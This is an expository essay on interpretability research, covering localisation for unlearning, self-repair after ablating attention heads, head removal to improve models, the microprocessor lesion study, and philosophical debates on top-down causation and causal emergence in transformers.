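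The evidence that knowing where a model stores knowledge helps to remove it has been weak. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which updating randomly chosen regions of a model removed knowledge as effectively as updating the regions that a localisation method had selected. But the methods may have selected the wrong regions. This is hard to check because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, and comparing localisation methods with one another shows only whether they agree.

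Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing which weights would store the knowledge. They further trained two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on text that included invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups formed the set to forget and the other three formed the set to keep.

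The researchers then ran published unlearning methods and checked which weights had changed. They ranked the weights by how each method changed them, and defined precision as the probability that a random weight from the forget groups ranks above a random weight from elsewhere, with 0.5 being chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best published method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses very well. A simple method scored 0.915, as expected, because the researchers had restricted it to the correct weights.

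In a more informative test, the researchers tried to recover the forgotten addresses by fine-tuning each model on other people's personal details and then asking for the addresses up to 200 times. The method that used the correct location leaked the fewest addresses. This suggests that accurate location can make removal more durable, although the method did no better than SimNPO for phone and driver's licence numbers.

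The experiment shows how useful a location would be if one had it. Ordinary training doesn't confine each person's details to chosen weights, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that such knowledge may not be very localised. The location in the experiment was also a set of individual weights scattered randomly across the network, not a component such as a head or a layer, so a search by component could not have found it precisely.

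Even an exact location may hold other knowledge that the developer wants to keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and the same three algorithms. Under all three, the trade-off between forgetting and retaining was better in models with less entangled representations, where the knowledge to forget shared less structure with the rest. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly treats location as one input to the choice of which weights to update, a choice that may need to change as unlearning proceeds.

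### Self-repair

Predicting the effect of damaging a component seems easier than inferring from that effect what the component normally does, because one can inflict the damage and observe the result. In *self-repair*, later components make up for some of what an ablation removes. The best-known case is the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that other layers compensate for an ablated attention layer even in models trained without dropout.

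Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If nothing else responded, ablating the head would lower the score by that amount, so

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

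If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the ablation shows less than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

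Part of this involves no other component taking over. Before the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains is amplified. For a head in the last layer, with no components after it,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

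If the original score is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 per cent rescaling therefore offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling may account for 30 per cent of self-repair. They attribute another part to small sets of neurons that normally erase what a head writes and erase less when the head is removed, and they doubt that a single mechanism explains the rest.

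Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one mechanism explains most of it. In four models with seven to nine billion parameters, they studied judgements of whether a statement is true or false. One or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength, or dose, λ. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the core the value it has on the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct verdict:

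contribution = base + slope × λ

A unit with a base of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the core's signal is absent and 4 when it is reversed. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases. It counteracts the core in normal operation, and the counteraction disappears with the signal. Someone who compared only the intact and damaged models would conclude that the unit was compensating for the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. In Gemma 2 9B, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to 3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

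Of 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 followed the rule, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line to the results at three doses and used it to predict the results at two intermediate doses, with a median error of 9 per cent of the unit's range. This is good evidence that the response is gradual and doesn't switch on when something breaks. But the evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at one token, and the researchers chose the units because their output weights favoured or suppressed words to do with truth.

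The dose also shows why ablations are hard to compare, since the same ablation can reverse a neuron's signal on one prompt and strengthen it on another. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to zero, which is outside this range on the "false" side, gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, strongly reversing the normal signal, and a dose of 3 on the false one, tripling it.

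Counterweights may not be the whole explanation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one after another. The heads that normally suppress the retrieved token gradually stopped doing so, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, but backup heads also responded more strongly. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads didn't reproduce that response, so it must depend on less direct routes.

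An ablation correctly measures the net effect of losing a part in an otherwise intact network. Researchers go wrong when they treat this effect as the part's normal contribution, or expect it to stay the same after other parts are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the fact that the effect depends on which other parts are present. It removes a known circuit, then searches for components that have become important in its absence.

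### Removing heads to improve a model

If removing a head can make a model worse at a task, it might also make the model better. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such heads in three models with about three billion parameters. For each task they switched off every head in turn on one set of questions, kept the ten most promising, and tried all 175 combinations of one, two or three of them. They then tested the best combination on new questions, without any retraining. The gains are in percentage points:

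| Model | Arithmetic | Yes-or-no questions | Choosing a text's ending | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

SmolLM3's arithmetic score rose from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent, which is far too much to be luck on 1,000 test questions. Some of the smaller gains are less certain. Qwen's arithmetic gain was 14 questions, and Nguyen and colleagues say they don't know how much the selected heads would change with a different sample. The table also doesn't show any loss in performance on other tasks from the same removals.

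It seems odd that training would leave harmful heads in place. Nguyen and colleagues show how this could happen with a small attention model that learns two tasks. Each input variable is 1 or −1 at random:

- Task A: the input contains U and V, and the right answer is bV.
- Task B: the input contains U and W, and the right answer is aU + cW.

The model multiplies each variable by a coefficient and adds the results. It can't tell which task it is doing, so it needs one coefficient w for U in both, although task A requires 0 and task B requires a. Training can make the coefficients of V and W exactly right, which leaves an average squared error of w² on task A and (w − a)² on task B. With a = 2, the best compromise is w = 1:

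| Coefficient of U | Error on task A | Error on task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, after training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w = 0, after removal | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Removing U's contribution makes task A perfect and task B four times worse. Removing a head has this effect only if the head carries U and neither V nor W. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random starting values concentrates each variable in one head. With three heads, V and W each have a two-in-three chance of ending up outside U's head, so the probability that U has a head to itself is 4/9. If V shares U's head, removing that head also removes the answer to task A, and the error becomes b² instead of 0.

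In this model, the head supplies U, which causes errors on task A but is essential for task B. A researcher who tested only one task would correctly identify one effect and miss the other. The model is far simpler than a language model, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that it explains the gains in the table. Still, it gives a reason to measure other tasks before permanently removing a head.

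### The Donkey Kong transistor

Damaging part of a system can give a badly misleading picture of what that part does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed this by applying methods from brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check the results against how it actually works.

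"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that removed each of a chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. By the usual tests, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong is both necessary for that game and specific to it.

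The chip's transistors form parts such as adders, which carry out simple operations for any program, so no transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. When a transistor is disabled, a game fails if it needs the missing operation to start. Finding a "Donkey Kong transistor" therefore shows only how disabling one transistor affects three games, and an engineer can learn very little from it about the transistor's job.

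Localising a function to a larger unit can give a more sensible answer. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about brain research, a neuropsychologist examines computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with faulty displays have damaged video cards. She is right that the card is necessary for video, but she doesn't know how it produces a picture. Jonas and Kording likewise accept that damaging the whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they deny that this amounts to understanding.

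### Better tests than damage alone

The processor study is a stronger objection to localising by damage on a few complicated tasks than to localisation in general. Jonas and Kording themselves say that lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Isolating one operation is very hard in a brain but much easier in a language model, because researchers can test the model on thousands of bare sums that differ in one digit.

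Restoration gives a second check on what a part does. If a head supplies the first number in a sum, copying its output from "46 + 15" into a run on "86 + 15" should move the answer from 101 towards 61. A head that merely keeps the network running wouldn't produce this particular change. Restoration therefore supports a claim about the information a part carries, which an explanation needs. It doesn't always show where to edit, since causal tracing, a restoration test, failed to find the best layers.

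An account of a part's function should also predict something new. If a transistor serves only Donkey Kong, removing it should leave a fourth game unharmed. If it belongs to an adder, removing it should cause errors in every program that uses that adder, including programs the researcher has never run. The account of the circuit for closing nested lists correctly predicted errors on long lists in other models. Ahmad and colleagues' lines passed a narrower test, at doses the researchers hadn't used to fit them.

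Hase and colleagues point out that many studies confirm a location by editing there and seeing the behaviour change. This is weak evidence if the edit works almost anywhere, as ROME did in GPT-J. The evidence would be much stronger if the same edit, at equal size, failed in other layers.

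## Does the whole cause anything that its parts do not?

Changing one direction in a model's residual stream can alter the activity of thousands of later neurons. Describing this as the whole network controlling its parts implies, if taken literally, that the network has causal powers beyond those of its heads, neurons and connections. Philosophers who study mechanisms mostly agree that a whole can't act on its own parts, though some accept a weaker claim that sounds much the same.

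### Two arguments against whole-to-part causation

The *exclusion argument* is best known from the work of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer, and someone explains this by saying that it had slipped out of its assistant character. The character consists of a pattern of activations, and those activations, together with the weights, are already enough to produce the answer, so the character seems to cause nothing more. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, describes the apparent consequence as causal powers that "drain away" to the lowest level.

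If this argument shows that directions cause nothing, it also shows that attention heads cause nothing, because activations in turn consist of electrical charges in a chip. Most critics of the top-down view would not want that conclusion. Someone who believes that five heads cause a model to add correctly can't use the argument against directions alone.

Carl Craver and William Bechtel have a narrower objection, which concerns only wholes and their own parts. The parts *constitute* the whole, and constitution isn't causation. Amin, in *The Philosopher's Error*, lists three differences that Craver sees between them:

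- A cause is distinct from its effect, but nobody can change the behaviour of a whole separately from the behaviour of its parts.
- A cause comes before its effect, but a whole and its parts exist at the same time.
- Causation runs in one direction, but changing the whole changes the parts and changing the parts changes the whole.

In Craver's example, the movements of the heart's chambers don't cause the heartbeat, because together they are the heartbeat. Similarly, a projection in the residual stream can't have caused an earlier head's contribution to it, because that contribution is one of the numbers that make it up.

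### Macro variables as causes

James Woodward accepts that a whole can't act on its parts, but he defends a kind of top-down causation. On his *interventionist* account, X causes Y if an intervention that changes X, and affects Y only through X, would change Y. Causation is then a relation between variables, so a variable that describes a whole can cause a change in a variable that describes one of its parts.

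Amin reports Woodward's example of a nerve cell. Ion channels are part of the cell's membrane, and the voltage across the whole membrane affects how easily they let ions through. Experimenters can set the voltage and observe the channels respond after a very short delay. The channels then change the voltage in turn. Adding times to the variables removes the apparent circle:

voltage at time 1 → channels at time 2 → voltage at time 3

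*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from economics. Buyers and sellers together produce the price of fuel, and the price then affects what each of them decides to do.

Interventionism also gives a reply to the exclusion argument. Many arrangements of ions produce the same voltage, and if the channels respond to all of them in the same way, the exact arrangement makes no difference. Voltage is then the right variable to manipulate, even though every change in voltage is also a change in the ions.

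This reply works only if different ways of setting the macro variable have roughly the same effect. Total cholesterol fails this test as a cause of heart disease because its main components affect the heart differently, so the effect of a rise in the total depends on which component rose. A model's position on the Assistant Axis has the same weakness as a cause of harmful answers, because the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant persona.

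### Context, selection and constraint

The physicist George Ellis makes a stronger claim in *Top-down causation and emergence*. He counts an effect as top-down if changing a higher-level condition alters what happens at a lower level. He sees good evidence of this when many lower-level states correspond to the same higher-level state and lead to the same outcome. For example, compressing a gas makes its molecules move faster however they were arranged beforehand.

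Ellis distinguishes five kinds of top-down causation. In the algorithmic kind, structure and starting conditions determine the outcome, as when a program determines what a computer's transistors do. Feedback control steers a system towards a fixed goal, as a thermostat does. Adaptive selection preserves whatever suits its environment, which is how polar bears came to have genes for white fur. The other two kinds are feedback control that adapts and the effects of the human mind on the physical world. Ellis argues that some higher-level causes aren't summaries of lower-level states. For example, the rules of chess control how the pieces move but aren't determined by any property of the pieces.

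All these examples work through ordinary physical processes. A gas heats up because its molecules rebound faster from the advancing wall. A program is stored in memory as electrical charges, and the transistors respond to those charges. The rules of chess affect a game through the players who know them. Ellis himself says that "the lower levels do the work". His examples show that context can determine what a part does, and that knowing the part in isolation isn't enough. But the context consists of other things, or of the same system at an earlier time, so Craver could accept every example.

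Amin rejects the consensus more directly. He finds it odd to say that changing the membrane's voltage changes the channels while denying that the membrane affects its channels. He uses Lauren Ross's idea of a *causal constraint* to explain how a whole could act on its parts. A riverbank limits where the water can go, though it doesn't set the water moving. Changing the bank changes the flow, so an interventionist can count the bank as a cause.

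Amin argues that the brain's large-scale wiring constrains lower-level mechanisms in this way. He cites a study in which Weninger and colleagues compared a model of the wiring with a randomised network with the same number and strength of connections. The real wiring needed less energy to move between brain states, especially to reach those with high information content.

This is good evidence that the arrangement of connections matters, but weaker evidence that a whole acts on its parts. Neural activity passes through the wiring but is not part of it, just as water is not part of a riverbank. Ross also describes constraints as external to the process they limit, which is hard to reconcile with a whole that consists of that process. A transformer's weights constrain its activations in the same way, and both sides can accept this as ordinary causation.

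### Effective information

In 2013, Hoel and two colleagues tried to answer this question by measurement. Their theory of *causal emergence* compares how strongly causes and effects are connected in a detailed description of a system and in a coarser one. Despite the similar name, it differs from synergy-based measures of emergence, which quantify the information that parts provide only in combination.

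The theory uses *effective information* (EI), which Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, calculates by setting a system to each of its n possible states equally often and observing the next state:

EI = I(state set by the intervention; next state)

Causal emergence occurs if the coarser description has the higher EI. Suppose that a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, while state 4 leads back to itself. Setting each state a quarter of the time makes the next state 1 on three quarters of occasions and 4 on the rest. Nothing is random once the starting state is known, so EI equals the entropy of the next state:

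EI of the detailed description = −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.811 bits

Now group states 1, 2 and 3 as A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. Setting each of them half the time gives

EI of the grouped description = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

The grouped description therefore has 0.189 bits more, even though it leaves out information about the system. Hoel explains such gains by splitting EI into three quantities:

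EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single certain successor, and 0 if every state's successor is random. Degeneracy measures how much different states converge on the same successors. It is 0 if all states are equally common as successors, and 1 if every state has the same successor.

| Description | log₂ n | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
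| Four states | 2 | 1 | 0.594 | 0.811 bits |
| Two groups | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

Grouping states always lowers log₂ n, so EI can rise only if determinism increases or degeneracy falls by enough to compensate. In a noisy system, grouping can average out the noise. A deterministic system has no noise to remove, so grouping can raise its EI only by reducing degeneracy, which occurs when many states share one effect. In Hoel's example of six connected AND gates, grouping raised EI from 2.43 to 3 bits in this way.

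Apart from small hardware effects, a transformer computes its token probabilities deterministically. Randomness enters only when it picks a token. Any gain in effective information (EI) within a single pass would therefore have to come from convergence. A neuron that outputs zero for every negative input is a simple example, because all those inputs have the same effect on later layers.

### The choice of interventions

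In the four-state example, the two calculations describe different experiments. The detailed one sets state 4 a quarter of the time, while the grouped one sets it half the time, under the name B. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, argues that this difference produces the whole gain. Using the same probabilities for both descriptions removes it:

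| How often the experiment sets state 4 | Information, four states | Information, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

(In the second row, states 1, 2 and 3 each have a probability of one sixth.) The result holds for any system, because the exact state determines its group and so must predict the future at least as well as the group does.

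In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel called this criticism a misunderstanding. *Causal Emergence 2.0* defends equal probabilities at every scale with the example of a light switch. Someone who wants to know how well the switch controls a bulb should try "on" and "off" equally often. It would be absurd to weight the positions by how many atomic arrangements correspond to each. This is a good reason to use equal probabilities when studying switches, but it doesn't show that a difference between two experiments is a causal power that the atoms lack.

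### Hoel's revision of 2025

*Causal Emergence 2.0* replaces EI with a score that depends less on this choice. Its simplest version uses two properties of a cause:

sufficiency = P(effect | cause)

necessity = 1 − P(effect | some other cause)

score = average sufficiency + average necessity − 1

In the four-state system, every state is sufficient for its successor. But state 1 has a necessity of only one third for ending up in state 1, because without it as a starting point, two of the three remaining states still lead there. States 2 and 3 also have a necessity of one third, while state 4 has a necessity of 1. The average necessity is therefore one half, and so is the score. For the two groups, sufficiency and necessity are both 1, which gives a score of 1.

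This gain remains after Aaronson's correction. However often A and B occur, each is fully sufficient and fully necessary for its own effect. If the experiment sets state 4 half the time, the detailed description's score rises to 0.8, still below 1. Exact states can predict the future perfectly and still be less necessary for what happens. Hoel makes the same point with a thermostat that reads 20°C. Many other arrangements of the air molecules would have given that reading, but no other temperature would have.

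The new theory also divides the score among scales instead of selecting a single one. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises the score from 1/2 to 2/3, and adding state 3 raises it to 1. The detailed description therefore contributes 1/2, the intermediate one 1/6 and the final one 1/3. For larger systems, these shares can depend on the order in which states are grouped, and Hoel acknowledges that he does not yet have a method for combining all the possible orders.

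In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) had already found that a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology and statistics could all be higher for a coarser description of a system. This is weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations, because they also proved that the measures combine the same few ingredients, mainly sufficiency and necessity.

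Hoel's revised theory is a precise version of the interventionist claim that a coarse variable can be the better choice of cause. It doesn't give wholes any influence beyond that of their parts, because the transitions between the four states determine everything that happens to A and B. Hoel stresses that causal emergence can occur in systems that reduce completely to their smallest parts.

### Measurements in trained networks

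In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured the effective information (EI) between neighbouring layers of small networks as the networks learned to classify flowers or handwritten digits. They filled one layer with random activations and calculated how much information about them reached the next. EI changed most when the networks' errors were falling fastest. When they added redundant layers to a network, those layers' causal properties hardly changed during training.

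These results concern changes in the connections between layers and don't compare a detailed description with a coarse one, so they aren't evidence of causal emergence. The method would also be hard to apply to a language model. Each measurement took ten million random samples, even though the widest layer in these networks had only 25 units. The residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries. Random activations also differ greatly from those that real text produces, which is a problem for some kinds of ablation too.

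Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared two levels of a fixed recurrent network with a small trainable layer, a "bottleneck", that learned to predict the next step of a time series. The macro variable was a three-number summary of the bottleneck's activity, and the parts were the neurons of the recurrent network. Ψ, the practical synergy-based test, fell and then rose during training. Networks with higher Ψ also generalised better.

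Ψ measures prediction from observed activity, so this correlation doesn't show that the macro variable improved generalisation. Another of their experiments gives better causal evidence. Without the bottleneck, the network learned its training data but failed on rotated versions of it and on new systems. The network therefore needs the bottleneck to generalise, but the bottleneck is one of its parts, so this result doesn't show that the whole causes anything its parts do not.

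Information-theoretic terms can make such findings sound stronger than they are. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) relates a measure of causal emergence in reinforcement-learning agents to their final reward. The measure includes a term named "downward causation", which is the information that the whole carries about the future of single components. A whole can carry such information without affecting its components, for example if an earlier event influenced both.

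According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), a higher EI is evidence of emergence only after someone has specified a valid map between the detailed and coarse descriptions, so that the coarse dynamics summarise the detailed ones. The studies of layers and of the bottleneck don't supply such a comparison for a language model.

### Causal routes in a transformer

In brain research, "top-down" often refers to signals that higher areas send back to lower ones. A transformer has no such connections within a pass. If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, then

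h(ℓ, t) depends only on h(ℓ − 1, s), for positions s up to t

Layer 30 therefore can't affect layer 5 at the same position. It can't affect layer 5 at a later position either, because attention in layer 5 uses only layer 4's output. But three other routes can produce effects that look like top-down control.

After the last layer, the model picks a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. The results of layer 30 can then influence layer 5. In a standard transformer, this is the only route from late layers back to early ones, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits. Llama-3.3-70B's recoveries from steering may depend on this route, since off-topic text was enough to make even an unsteered copy restart. The route resembles Ellis's feedback control, but the output of one pass affects the next pass, not the computation that produced it.

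**Training.** Each training step changes a weight according to its effect on the error of the whole network:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (rate at which the error changes with the weight)

The old weights and the training text together produce the new weights, and each weight's share of the error reaches it through a chain of local calculations. One part's development can therefore depend on the state of another, as in the simple model of how induction heads form. Selection in Ellis's examples depends on the environment in much the same way. After training, this history explains why the network contains a certain head but has no further influence on what the head does.

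**Early variables that control later units.** Suppose that a neuron's output is

max(0, content + 6 × gate − 5)

When the content is 3, the neuron outputs 0 if the gate is 0 and 4 if the gate is 1. A single attention head could write this gate into the residual stream and switch on thousands of such neurons. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small similarly change where the name mover heads attend. They have a wide effect for such a small group, but they are still parts of the network acting on other parts.

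The gate can also be a macro variable, such as a projection to which many components contribute. If the projection is measured after layer 20, its contributors all lie in layers 1 to 20, and the units it affects lie in layer 21 and beyond. On Woodward's account, the projection can count as a cause of changes in those later units. Craver's objection doesn't apply, because the later units don't help constitute the projection.

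### Testing a high-level account

An interventionist who claims that a macro variable is a cause needs to show that the network uses it. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced a test for this, called *causal abstraction*, into research on neural networks. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, match each of its variables to some part of the network's activity, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activity.

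Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers hypothesise that it starts by adding the first two. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copy the activity that supposedly represents the first subtotal from the second run into the first. If they are right, this replaces a subtotal of 3 with 9, so the answer should change from 6 to 12. If the copied activity represents only the first number, the answer will be 9, and if it represents the final total, the answer will be 15. The share of such interventions that produce the predicted answer measures how well the hypothesised algorithm matches the network.

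This is activation patching with a more demanding prediction, which covers both what the copied activity represents and how the network uses it. The matching activity can belong to a single head or neuron, or it can be one or more directions spread over many units, so the test is suitable for macro variables.

The freedom to choose the match is also the method's main weakness. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They also obtained perfect match scores on the indirect-object task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. A sufficiently flexible map can read the whole input from the activations, do the calculation itself, and then choose activations that make the network give the required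 answer, so the match reveals more about the map than about the network.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can't do much calculation of their own. But in doing so they assume that the network represents its variables linearly, and they will miss any that it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is informative only when combined with an assumption about how networks represent information. Running the same search on an untrained network would be a useful check, because if the search finds the algorithm there too, finding it in the trained network isn't evidence that the network learned it.

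### Where "top-down" goes beyond the evidence

Experiments on steering and on the J-space show that changing one variable can predictably alter many later units. "Top-down" describes this fairly if it means that researchers start from a macro variable, or that the variable has wide influence. Krakauer and colleagues' conclusion that psychological constructs can change a network is also defensible on the interventionist reading, if someone can specify the construct and show what changing it does.

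The term "top-down" is too strong if it implies that the whole network determines something that its components and their connections leave open. To support that claim, an experiment would have to hold every component's output fixed, change only the state of the whole, and find a different result. This is impossible in a transformer, because fixing the embedding and every component's output also fixes every projection of the residual stream. In a steering experiment, researchers add a vector from outside the network, and later components respond to it as they would to any other input.
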